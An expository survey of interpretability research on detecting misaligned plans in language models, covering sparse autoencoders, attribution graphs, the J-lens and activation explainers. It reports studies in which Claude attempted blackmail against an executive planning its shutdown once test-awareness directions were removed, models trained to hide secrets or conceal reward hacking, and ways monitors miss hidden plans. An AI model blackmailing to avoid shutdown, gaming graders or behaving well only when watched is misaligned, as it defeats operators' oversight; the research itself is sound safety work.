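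The Alignment Research Center (ARC) measures its progress against random sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and counting how often each outcome occurs. Sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million trials have only about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it. ARC currently conjectures, as *Competing with sampling* describes, that a method given enough information about a network's structure can estimate its behaviour at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights. Even complete success on these untrained networks would fall far short of success on a trained predictor with a world model.

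In *Returning to ARC*, the group's returning executive director plans to spend six months finding such explanations and using them to detect misalignment. A critic in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* doubts that the explanations would cover the right things. An AI's hidden plan against its operators may contribute nothing to its measured performance, so an explanation of that performance could leave the plan out. Including the plan by covering every detail irrelevant to performance would be impractical. In a later comment, a researcher who had returned to ARC claimed that the group had much clearer answers to most of the critic's questions in 2026 than a year earlier, but said these answers might not be more comforting.

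The outside summary expresses hope for alignment methods that people can read. *Competing with sampling* instead describes the aim of producing explanations for an algorithm to use, and these may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. The algorithm would give operators a warning or a probability, and they could check its estimates against samples wherever failures are common enough to count. But they still couldn't read the plan that set off the warning.

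## Finding human-readable features and circuits in trained networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want explanations that people can read, while ARC is willing to accept ones that only an algorithm can use. Nobody designed the networks these researchers study to be legible, so they try to reverse-engineer the computation by searching the activations for features and then tracing how those features lead to an output. For conceptual legibility, a feature needs a short, true description, and the network has to use the feature in its computation.

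### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can start by looking at single neurons, each of which computes one entry in a layer's list of numbers. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in a picture. But most neurons in large language models seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has entries and so can't give each feature its own neuron.

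Suppose a layer in the workshop program has only two entries but must keep track of a leak, a fire and a thief. It can represent each one as a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the leak, (−0.5, 0.87) for the fire and (−0.5, −0.87) for the thief. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each entry by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

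| What is happening | Activation | Leak reading | Fire reading | Thief reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leak | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| fire | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| thief | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| leak and fire | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first entry is −0.5 for both a fire and a thief, so someone who inspects only that entry can't tell them apart. The network can, as long as only one event happens at a time. If each event occurs independently in 5 percent of moments, two or more coincide in only 0.7 percent of moments. If each occurs half the time, two or more coincide half the time, and the scheme is useless.

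Elhage and colleagues saw this in small networks trained to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that if two neighbouring features in the pentagon are both active at strength 1, interference makes each read as 1.31. Longer lists of numbers can store far more features, because the number of directions that barely interfere grows exponentially with the length of the list.

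Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear how much of this carries over to large networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, if a network stores only as many features as it has neurons but represents them as directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Either way, researchers have to look for directions instead of single neurons.

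Researchers may not understand the directions they find. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that people understand, but they wanted to include features that people might not understand. AlphaFold, for example, might have a feature for a useful chemical structure that no chemist would recognise at first.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A linear probe needs somebody to supply the concept. A **sparse autoencoder** instead learns a whole dictionary of directions from the activations, without labels. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, used on one of them. It processes an activation x in three steps:

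1. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the entries of x for each feature i in the dictionary, and adds a constant.
2. A function called ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which switches most features off. What remains is the feature's strength, f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i).
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction d_i by its strength and adds everything up, together with a constant c. The result, x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i, is a reconstruction of x.

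Training lowers the average of this loss over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty for every active feature, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

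Suppose a dictionary contains the three directions from the workshop, its encoder uses the same directions, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1. A leak alone gives a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 0.1. A leak and a fire together give strengths of 0.5 each, so the reconstruction is only half as long as the activation. The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.1, for a loss of 0.35. This dictionary therefore does well only if such combinations are rare.

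Without the sparsity penalty, a dictionary with more directions than the activation has entries could reconstruct the activation perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The penalty favours reconstructions that use few features at a time, which is a reasonable guess about how networks store concepts. But the loss doesn't measure whether the features match human concepts or how the network uses its activations, so researchers have to establish both afterwards.

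### How researchers label a feature and test the label

A researcher, or more often a language model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label such as "errors in code". To test the label, researchers have a language model use it alone to predict which new texts will activate the feature. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, the model sorts twenty texts, ten of which activate the unit. Labels for neurons in a small ordinary network led to 56.5 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, which shows that a short description can capture little of what activates such neurons.

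The score depends on which texts the model has to sort. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on randomly chosen fragments than on a selection that included the strongest examples. A label based on the strongest examples may therefore be accurate only for those examples.

Templeton and colleagues also had a language model rate, from 0 to 3, how well the texts that activated a feature matched its label. Texts that activated the feature strongly matched well, and those that activated it weakly matched less well. They found it harder to measure whether a feature is active whenever its concept is present. Operators need to know this too, because a "deception" feature that misses half of all deceptions would be a poor detector even if it never raised a false alarm.

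None of this shows that the network uses the feature. To test whether it does, researchers hold the feature at an artificially high or low strength while the network runs and check whether the output changes as one would expect from the label.

### The dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet

Before 2024, researchers had mostly tried sparse autoencoders on small networks. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time. Many features in the larger autoencoders were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In the largest, 65 percent of features were inactive throughout the sample, which leaves about 12 million working features.

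One of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its highest normal strength, Claude described itself as the bridge.

A feature for errors in code is closer to what operators need. It activated on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also responded to division by zero and other mistakes. Raising its strength made Claude report an error in a correct program. Forcing it far below zero made Claude give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.

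The label "errors in code" uses two everyday concepts, or 24 bits by the measure used earlier. It isn't quite accurate, since Templeton and colleagues suspected that other features cover other kinds of errors. The intervention is good evidence that the feature can affect the output, but it set the feature to several times its normal maximum, which puts the network in states it would not reach by itself. The evidence of ordinary use is better for a feature that responds to functions that add numbers. This feature was among the ten with the most influence when Claude worked out the result of such a function. When the researchers activated it on a function that multiplies, Claude gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2.

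Most of these features did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers. Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception and the pursuit of power, but warned against reading much into their existence. A model needs a concept of lying for harmless tasks too, such as summarising a novel about a liar.

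### Tracing a rhyme

A dictionary for one layer can show which concepts are active, but not how one leads to another. Its features usually combine many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so they are hard to trace through the next layer. To address this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders. A transcoder uses sparsely active features to imitate how a layer of neurons transforms its input, rather than to reconstruct a single activation.

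Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a method for following a computation on this. In a language model, layers of neurons process information at each token, and attention layers move information between tokens. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output token:

1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer of neurons and all later ones.
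2. They put these features in place of the neurons. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For the text they want to study, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add an error node wherever the two models still differ. On this text, the replacement model's output now matches the original exactly.
4. They calculate the influence of each active feature s on each later feature t as A = a_s · w, where a_s is the strength of s and w is the weight of the connection. The influences on t add up to its input.
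5. They remove whatever has little effect on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.
6. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
7. They intervene on these groups in the original model, to check that it responds as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because two models can reach the same output in different ways. Without the error nodes, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only 50 percent of test cases, which excluded tokens that were very easy to predict.

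Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggested that the model began choosing a rhyme before it wrote the second line, even though it writes one token at a time. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like".

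When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line in "habit" instead. They could also make the line end in "green" by adding a feature from another poem, but only if they added it at the line break. When they added "rabbit" or "green" this way in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the added word 70 percent of the time.

This is about as close as anyone has come to reading a plan inside a large network. The plan can be stated briefly as "end the line with rabbit", and the interventions show that the model used it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The dictionary may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and say that even the successful cases capture only a small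 part of the mechanism.

Another graph shows why operators would want to read a model's computation and not just ask the model about it. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimated that the sum was near 92, separately worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Each step of the method it actually used can be described briefly, although few people would add that way.

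### A contest with linear probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders let researchers do anything they couldn't do as well by other means. Their test task was detecting requests with harmful intent. Some requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous request. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

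The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it gives a random harmful request a higher reading than a random harmless one. A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 scored 0.999 on the new kinds of request. The best single feature from the dictionary could not fit the training examples. A combination of about twenty features fit them but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new requests. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a few clean concepts to carry over better than a probe that can use every entry in the activations. Retraining the dictionary on conversations closed only about half the gap.

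The team decided to stop prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it did not call them useless. It was unsure what the failure meant. Perhaps "harmful intent" has no simple definition in terms of the concepts the network uses, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail because the operators' concepts would not match the network's. Or perhaps the network has the right concepts and the dictionary missed or distorted them. Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even the best possible dictionary should beat a probe on this task.

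*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared dictionaries with simpler methods on many more datasets. Dictionaries sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to the simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they had wanted the dictionaries to do better, but promising early results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong competing method.

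*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also lists several successes that defenders can point to. For example, dictionary features have helped researchers remove bias from classifiers and find unwanted features in a model trained to predict human preferences. But each success is a single example, and not all of them were compared with strong alternatives.

A better defence is that dictionaries are meant to show operators concepts they had not thought to look for, which this contest doesn't test. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their harmful requests from the harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws.

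### What dictionaries leave out

Part of the gap in the DeepMind experiment comes from reconstruction error. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score on the new requests fell by 0.048. This means it would rank about one in twenty pairs of requests in the wrong order, instead of about one in a thousand. So the dictionary had discarded some information about harmful intent.

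The dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. Because variance is squared, the typical error could be up to 59 percent as large as the typical deviation from the average activation. The network computes with the whole activation, including this remainder. In an attribution graph, the remainder appears as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The remainder is the kind of side channel Wentworth wanted designers to rule out, and an operator can't assume that it contains only noise.

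The features a dictionary does find can also have misleading labels. Suppose a network represents a leaking bucket as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "bucket" and one for "leak". An accurate dictionary uses both features and incurs a penalty of 2λ. Another dictionary has a single feature for leaking buckets, whose direction is the sum of the two and has length 1.41. It reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of only 1.41λ, but its "bucket" feature is inactive whenever the bucket leaks.

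*A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption and proves that the sparsity penalty encourages it when one concept is a special case of another. "Bucket" then no longer describes the feature accurately. If the feature has fifty such exceptions and each takes two everyday concepts to name, an accurate description takes 12 + 50 × 24 = 1,212 bits. The exceptions are also likely to be important enough to have their own features, so an operator who monitors the "bucket" feature would miss some of the buckets he most wants to know about.

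Researchers may be able to fix absorption. Smith and colleagues say Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which change the loss only slightly, have made substantial progress on it. They think work on known faults like this is more valuable than further small improvements in reconstruction.

### Do dictionaries find the network's own concepts?

A convincing label might reflect the text more than the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the labels predicted the features' activity about as well as for trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about the current word. A feature for the word "bucket" then gets a short, accurate label, although the network has learned nothing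 about buckets.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They fixed either the features' directions or their patterns of activity at random values and let the autoencoder learn the rest. These handicapped dictionaries did nearly as well as normal ones on three standard tests:

| Test | Normal dictionary | Partly random dictionary |
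|---|---|---|
| labels predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| a few features identify a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| editing features changes the output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling, because researchers rely on interventions to show that a network computes with a feature, and a random direction can apparently pass such a test. An average score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own concepts, although random directions don't explain results as specific as the code-error feature.

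Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features a sparse autoencoder should find. Three of four modern types of sparse autoencoder accounted for about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. This is possible because a few common features can account for most of the variance. Operators may care most about rare features, such as one that represents a plan to disable an alarm.

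Dictionaries trained on the same network can differ in most of their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. For one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 appeared in the others. They concluded from this that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the network uses.

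The best reply so far is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in a new dictionary. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

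Gerasimov and colleagues also found a pattern among the unstable features. Different dictionaries seem to find the same small groups of dimensions but divide them up differently, much as two surveyors can describe the same floor using different axes, one with north and east and the other with northeast and southeast. This supports the view that dictionaries reflect something real in the network. It is less helpful to an operator who wants a name for each axis, because the network may have no preferred axes within such a group.

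### Circuit tracing in 2026

Attribution graphs have these problems too, and the cross-layer design adds another. Suppose a network finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Because a cross-layer feature can contribute to every later layer, a "Dallas" feature can produce "Austin" directly. The "Texas" feature can then stay off, which reduces the sparsity penalty. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, posted in February 2026, demonstrates this in a small logical network whose real steps are known, and gives preliminary evidence that it happens in language models. The graph then predicts the right output but omits a step. If the network were planning something dangerous, the omitted step could be the one that represents its intention.

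In the real Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues did find a "Texas" step. When they replaced it with "California", Claude answered "Sacramento". So the fault doesn't always occur. Interventions can sometimes confirm that a step exists, but they are less suited to revealing one that the graph leaves out. The graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why the model moved information from one token to another.

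The rhyme result has been hard to replicate in other models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) notes that outsiders can't test Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals because the model and the tools are proprietary. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four small open models instead. He reproduced the shape of the original graph of intervention effects but found no sign of a plan stored at the line break. In his last test, without a transcoder, he replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the activations alone.

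This doesn't refute the result for Claude, which is probably a far larger model. Small models may not plan their rhymes, which would fit the title of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). But the evidence for the best-known example of a readable plan still comes from one company's study of its own model.

Researchers still use the approach. Teams from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations jointly published replications and extensions of circuit tracing on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to image-generating models, and *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses it to study errors by language models that look up documents before answering. The subtitle of an October 2026 survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, names recoverability, interpretability and utility as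 its three concerns, and a dictionary can evidently do well on one of these but badly on another.

Some researchers have gone back to analyzing neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) claims in its subtitle that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". *ADAG* (2026) traces circuits through ordinary neurons and needs no learned dictionary. Using neurons avoids reconstruction error, because the network itself computes with them. But single neurons are harder to describe briefly, since they are often polysemantic.

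Whichever parts researchers use, someone has to read the resulting graph. Even after pruning, a graph for a single output token often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Suppose a graph has 256 features, each with a 36-bit label, and 20,000 connections. The labels take about 9,000 bits. The connections take 480,000 bits, with 8 bits for each of a connection's two ends and 8 for its strength. Describing how the features work together therefore takes about 50 times as many bits as labeling them, and a reply may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own graph.

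Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. *ADAG* groups them automatically and has a language model write a description of each group. This makes it practical to examine many more graphs, but the operator then relies on a second model's description of the first.

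## Turning a network's activations into sentences

A dictionary feature has no name until somebody writes one, but other methods get words directly from the activations. Early ones produced single words, and more recent ones produce whole paragraphs.

### From the logit lens to the J-lens

In its last step, a language model turns its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, using a fixed table of weights with one direction for each token. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the same table to an activation from a middle layer. The highest-scoring tokens are roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

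The logit lens works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in early ones, because it assumes that every layer stores a concept along the same direction. Suppose the logit lens decodes the first of two numbers as "bucket" and the second as "water", but a middle layer stores them the other way round. An activation of (0.9, 0.2) in that layer stands for water, but the logit lens decodes it as "bucket".

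Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for such differences with what they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they calculated how much a slight change in each entry of the activation changes the last activation, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging the results over 1,000 texts gave a table J for that layer. Apart from a rescaling step, they then read an activation h as

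scores = W · J · h

In the example, J swaps the two numbers and the lens outputs "water". Averaging removes what is specific to one text and leaves the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

### The J-space

Each token now has its own direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that one can build by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active at once. Twenty-five everyday concepts take 300 bits by the measure used earlier, so an operator could easily read them. But the resulting list has no grammar, so the words "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show how the model connects them.

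To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers asked it how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

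Random directions can also pass intervention tests, so the comparison with the rest of the activation matters more. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for a concept into its J-space part, which carried only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. They scaled both to the same strength and asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in the J-space part of a different item put that item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

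Most of what the network represents lies outside the J-space, which never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Variance doesn't measure how much a part affects the network's behavior, so the researchers also tested which tasks depend on the J-space. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

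In another test, researchers removed the ten most active word directions at every token. When they did this across the most layers, Claude got almost none of the two-step questions right, but its scores on multiple-choice questions and grammar judgements hardly changed. Anthropic describes this to general readers as a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions". However, Claude's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less when it wrote out the steps.

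Operators need to know whether dangerous planning uses the J-space. In one safety test, Claude had the opportunity to blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. Before Claude had written anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional". Claude attempted no blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words that suggest a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Claude's good behaviour therefore depended partly on its suspicion that it was being tested, which an operator would not have known from the answers alone.

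Gurnee and colleagues allow that some such plans might not show up. A well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as fluent Spanish does, and a plan may involve a concept that has no single-token name. They also could not make sense of some readings. The J-lens is probably incomplete, so a better method may be able to read part of what lies outside the J-space. Until someone finds one, part of the model is fairly legible, but a very large remainder can carry information that people cannot read.

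### Can a model report its own states?

Researchers can also ask the model what it is thinking about. They test whether the answer reflects the model's internal state by planting a concept in its activations and comparing that concept with the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes detect a planted concept and name it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but even in them the ability was "highly unreliable".

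Such tests need trials without a planted thought, because otherwise a model could score perfectly on detection by always reporting one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore uses a prompt that tells the model to expect a planted thought in only half the trials. It separately scores whether the model reports a planted thought and whether the model also names the right concept.

To test naming separately from detection, Gurnee and colleagues started Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and looked at which word came next. With nothing planted, the most likely word was "elephant". When they planted a concept while Claude read the question, Claude named it correctly in 54 percent of trials. The rate fell to 9 percent when they disabled the 1 percent of middle-layer attention units that were best at copying J-space content from one token to later ones. Disabling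 the same number of randomly chosen units did not lower the rate.

This is good evidence that some self-reports depend on internal states and are not just what a model has learned to say about itself. But naming one planted word is much easier than explaining a plan. When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which it had not used. A deceptive model could also lie to its operators.

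### Training a second model to read activations

Researchers can ask a separate model, called an activation explainer, about a model's activations instead of asking the model itself. They usually make the explainer by copying the original model and training the copy to answer these questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this with four language models in *Activation Oracles*.

The copy receives an ordinary question with a few placeholder tokens in front of it. After its second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the copy's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

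h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The copy then writes an answer as usual. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about an instruction the original model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive. The rest need no labels because the answer is up to twenty tokens that came just before or after the activations.

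Researchers tested the explainers on models trained to hide something, which the explainers had not encountered in their own training. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The explainer named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looks inside a model. On models that followed a coded instruction without revealing it, the explainer scored 59 percent and the best earlier method 52 percent. In a third test, the explainer had to identify the user's gender, which the model had learned to use but deny knowing.

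In the fourth test, the explainer received the difference between a model's activations before and after training on bad advice about a subject such as money. It did about as well as an existing tool, and both typically identified the subject. Across the four tests, the explainers at least matched every earlier method that uses a model's internals. In three, they also matched or beat methods that use only a model's outputs, such as prompting it to complete "The secret is".

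Karvonen and colleagues warn that their explainers often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information. The explainers can also succeed by text inversion, which means recovering the words the model just read and answering from those. An explainer that does this is no more informative than a person who reads the same text.

To exclude text inversion, one experiment used models trained on invented facts about 100 fictional people. Each model was then shown only a name, and the explainers had to state, for example, that person's favourite food from the model's activations. For the three openly available models, training raised the explainers' accuracy from about 5 to about 14 percent. The models themselves could answer more than 80 percent of such questions. Either the explainers missed most of the facts, or the activations at the name didn't contain them.

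*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found faults in the training questions and suggested using activations from several layers and tokens at once. According to the paper, larger gains are likely to come from a better training task that needs no labels.

### Rebuilding the activation from the text

Like ARC's reporters, these explainers learn from questions whose answers people already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the known answers with a check. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training rewards both for a small error:

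share of variance recovered = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the typical error was still 45 to 63 percent as large as the typical deviation from the average.

The researchers could not start from untrained copies because the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They first had another Claude model read pieces of text and guess what a language model would be thinking at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the activations before the researchers trained it for reconstruction.

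The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which only the question had been translated into English. They would probably not have thought to ask an activation explainer whether the user seemed Russian.

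The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about the general subject were more often right than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often right than those that appeared once. These rules of thumb are useful, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check them only for statements about the text, not for statements about what the model was thinking.

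Computation is another limit. Describing every token of a 300-token answer would take up to 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. But a trained pair carries over to lightly retrained versions of the same model with little loss, according to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

### Is this the explanation Yudkowsky warned of?

Yudkowsky warned about a system that chooses its words to make operators feel they understand. An activation explainer avoids the most dangerous part of this problem. It has no plan to get approved, and its training rewards matching a known answer or producing an accurate reconstruction, whether or not a reader finds the text convincing.

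But the verbalizer's text will tend to sound convincing. The verbalizer is first trained to imitate guesses about what a model might think, which Claude wrote from the input text alone. This makes it close to a human simulator at first. If the model under study had represented something that Claude missed, the guess would leave it out. Training for reconstruction then rewards the verbalizer for including it, provided that it changes the activation enough to affect the reconstruction.

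An explainer can guess more easily when it is given a question. When asked why a model had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, one explainer trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues invented a reason involving memorable brand names. The researchers put more weight on statements that explainers make unprompted. Developers can also bring back the selection Yudkowsky feared if they compare several explainers and keep the one whose descriptions they like best.

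### Telling a reading from a guess

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are plausible. In 2026, other researchers trained a verbalizer and reconstructor that started from deliberately implausible descriptions, for example that a baking recipe was about dogs. The pair rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a pair with a normal start, although 99.3 percent of the verbalizer's statements were implausible. If "dogs" always stands for baking, the reconstructor can learn the code. Even with a normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during training. It is unclear whether this also happens in larger models.

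Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. That rules out codes that depend on the choice of words, but a code in which "dogs" means baking would survive translation. In their more relevant deletion test, removing true statements from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

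A description can also help reconstruction by quoting the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained a version on twelve neighbouring activations, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. A reconstructor that saw only the last twelve tokens of the text, with no description, recovered 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full method. Much of a good score may therefore show only that the description identifies the text, not that it explains the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

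The simplest control is to give another model the text without the activations and ask it the same questions. If it does as well as the explainer, the explainer has added nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full text would probably do well on their main evaluations. They used those evaluations only to compare versions of their method.

A stronger test changes the internal state and leaves the text alone. One experiment came close to this by pushing Opus 4.6's activations towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. On all six sets of tasks, the descriptions mentioned testing more often when the activations were pushed towards that idea and less often when they were pushed away from it. The model wrote new answers each time, so the text could change too, but on some tasks its answers never mentioned a test.

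Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number while its instructions offered a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit included no request for one. A similar edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed a planned rhyme only about half the time.

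The hardest cases are models with a secret that researchers planted and can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model trained to exploit known flaws in its grading system and to hide that it did so. With the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations, an automated investigator could find the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so its descriptions of the flaws may come from its own earlier training rather than from the activations. Researchers could check this by giving it activations from an ordinary model and seeing whether the flaws still appear in its descriptions.

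None of these tests can show that an explanation includes everything important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to put a hidden trigger for bad behaviour into words even when other methods can detect it in the activations. An explainer built from that model might leave out the trigger while describing everything else accurately.

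## Networks built to compute with human concepts

Designers can build a network to compute with concepts that people understand, rather than trying to explain it after training. Researchers have built several such systems, and the results give some idea of how much legibility reduces capability.

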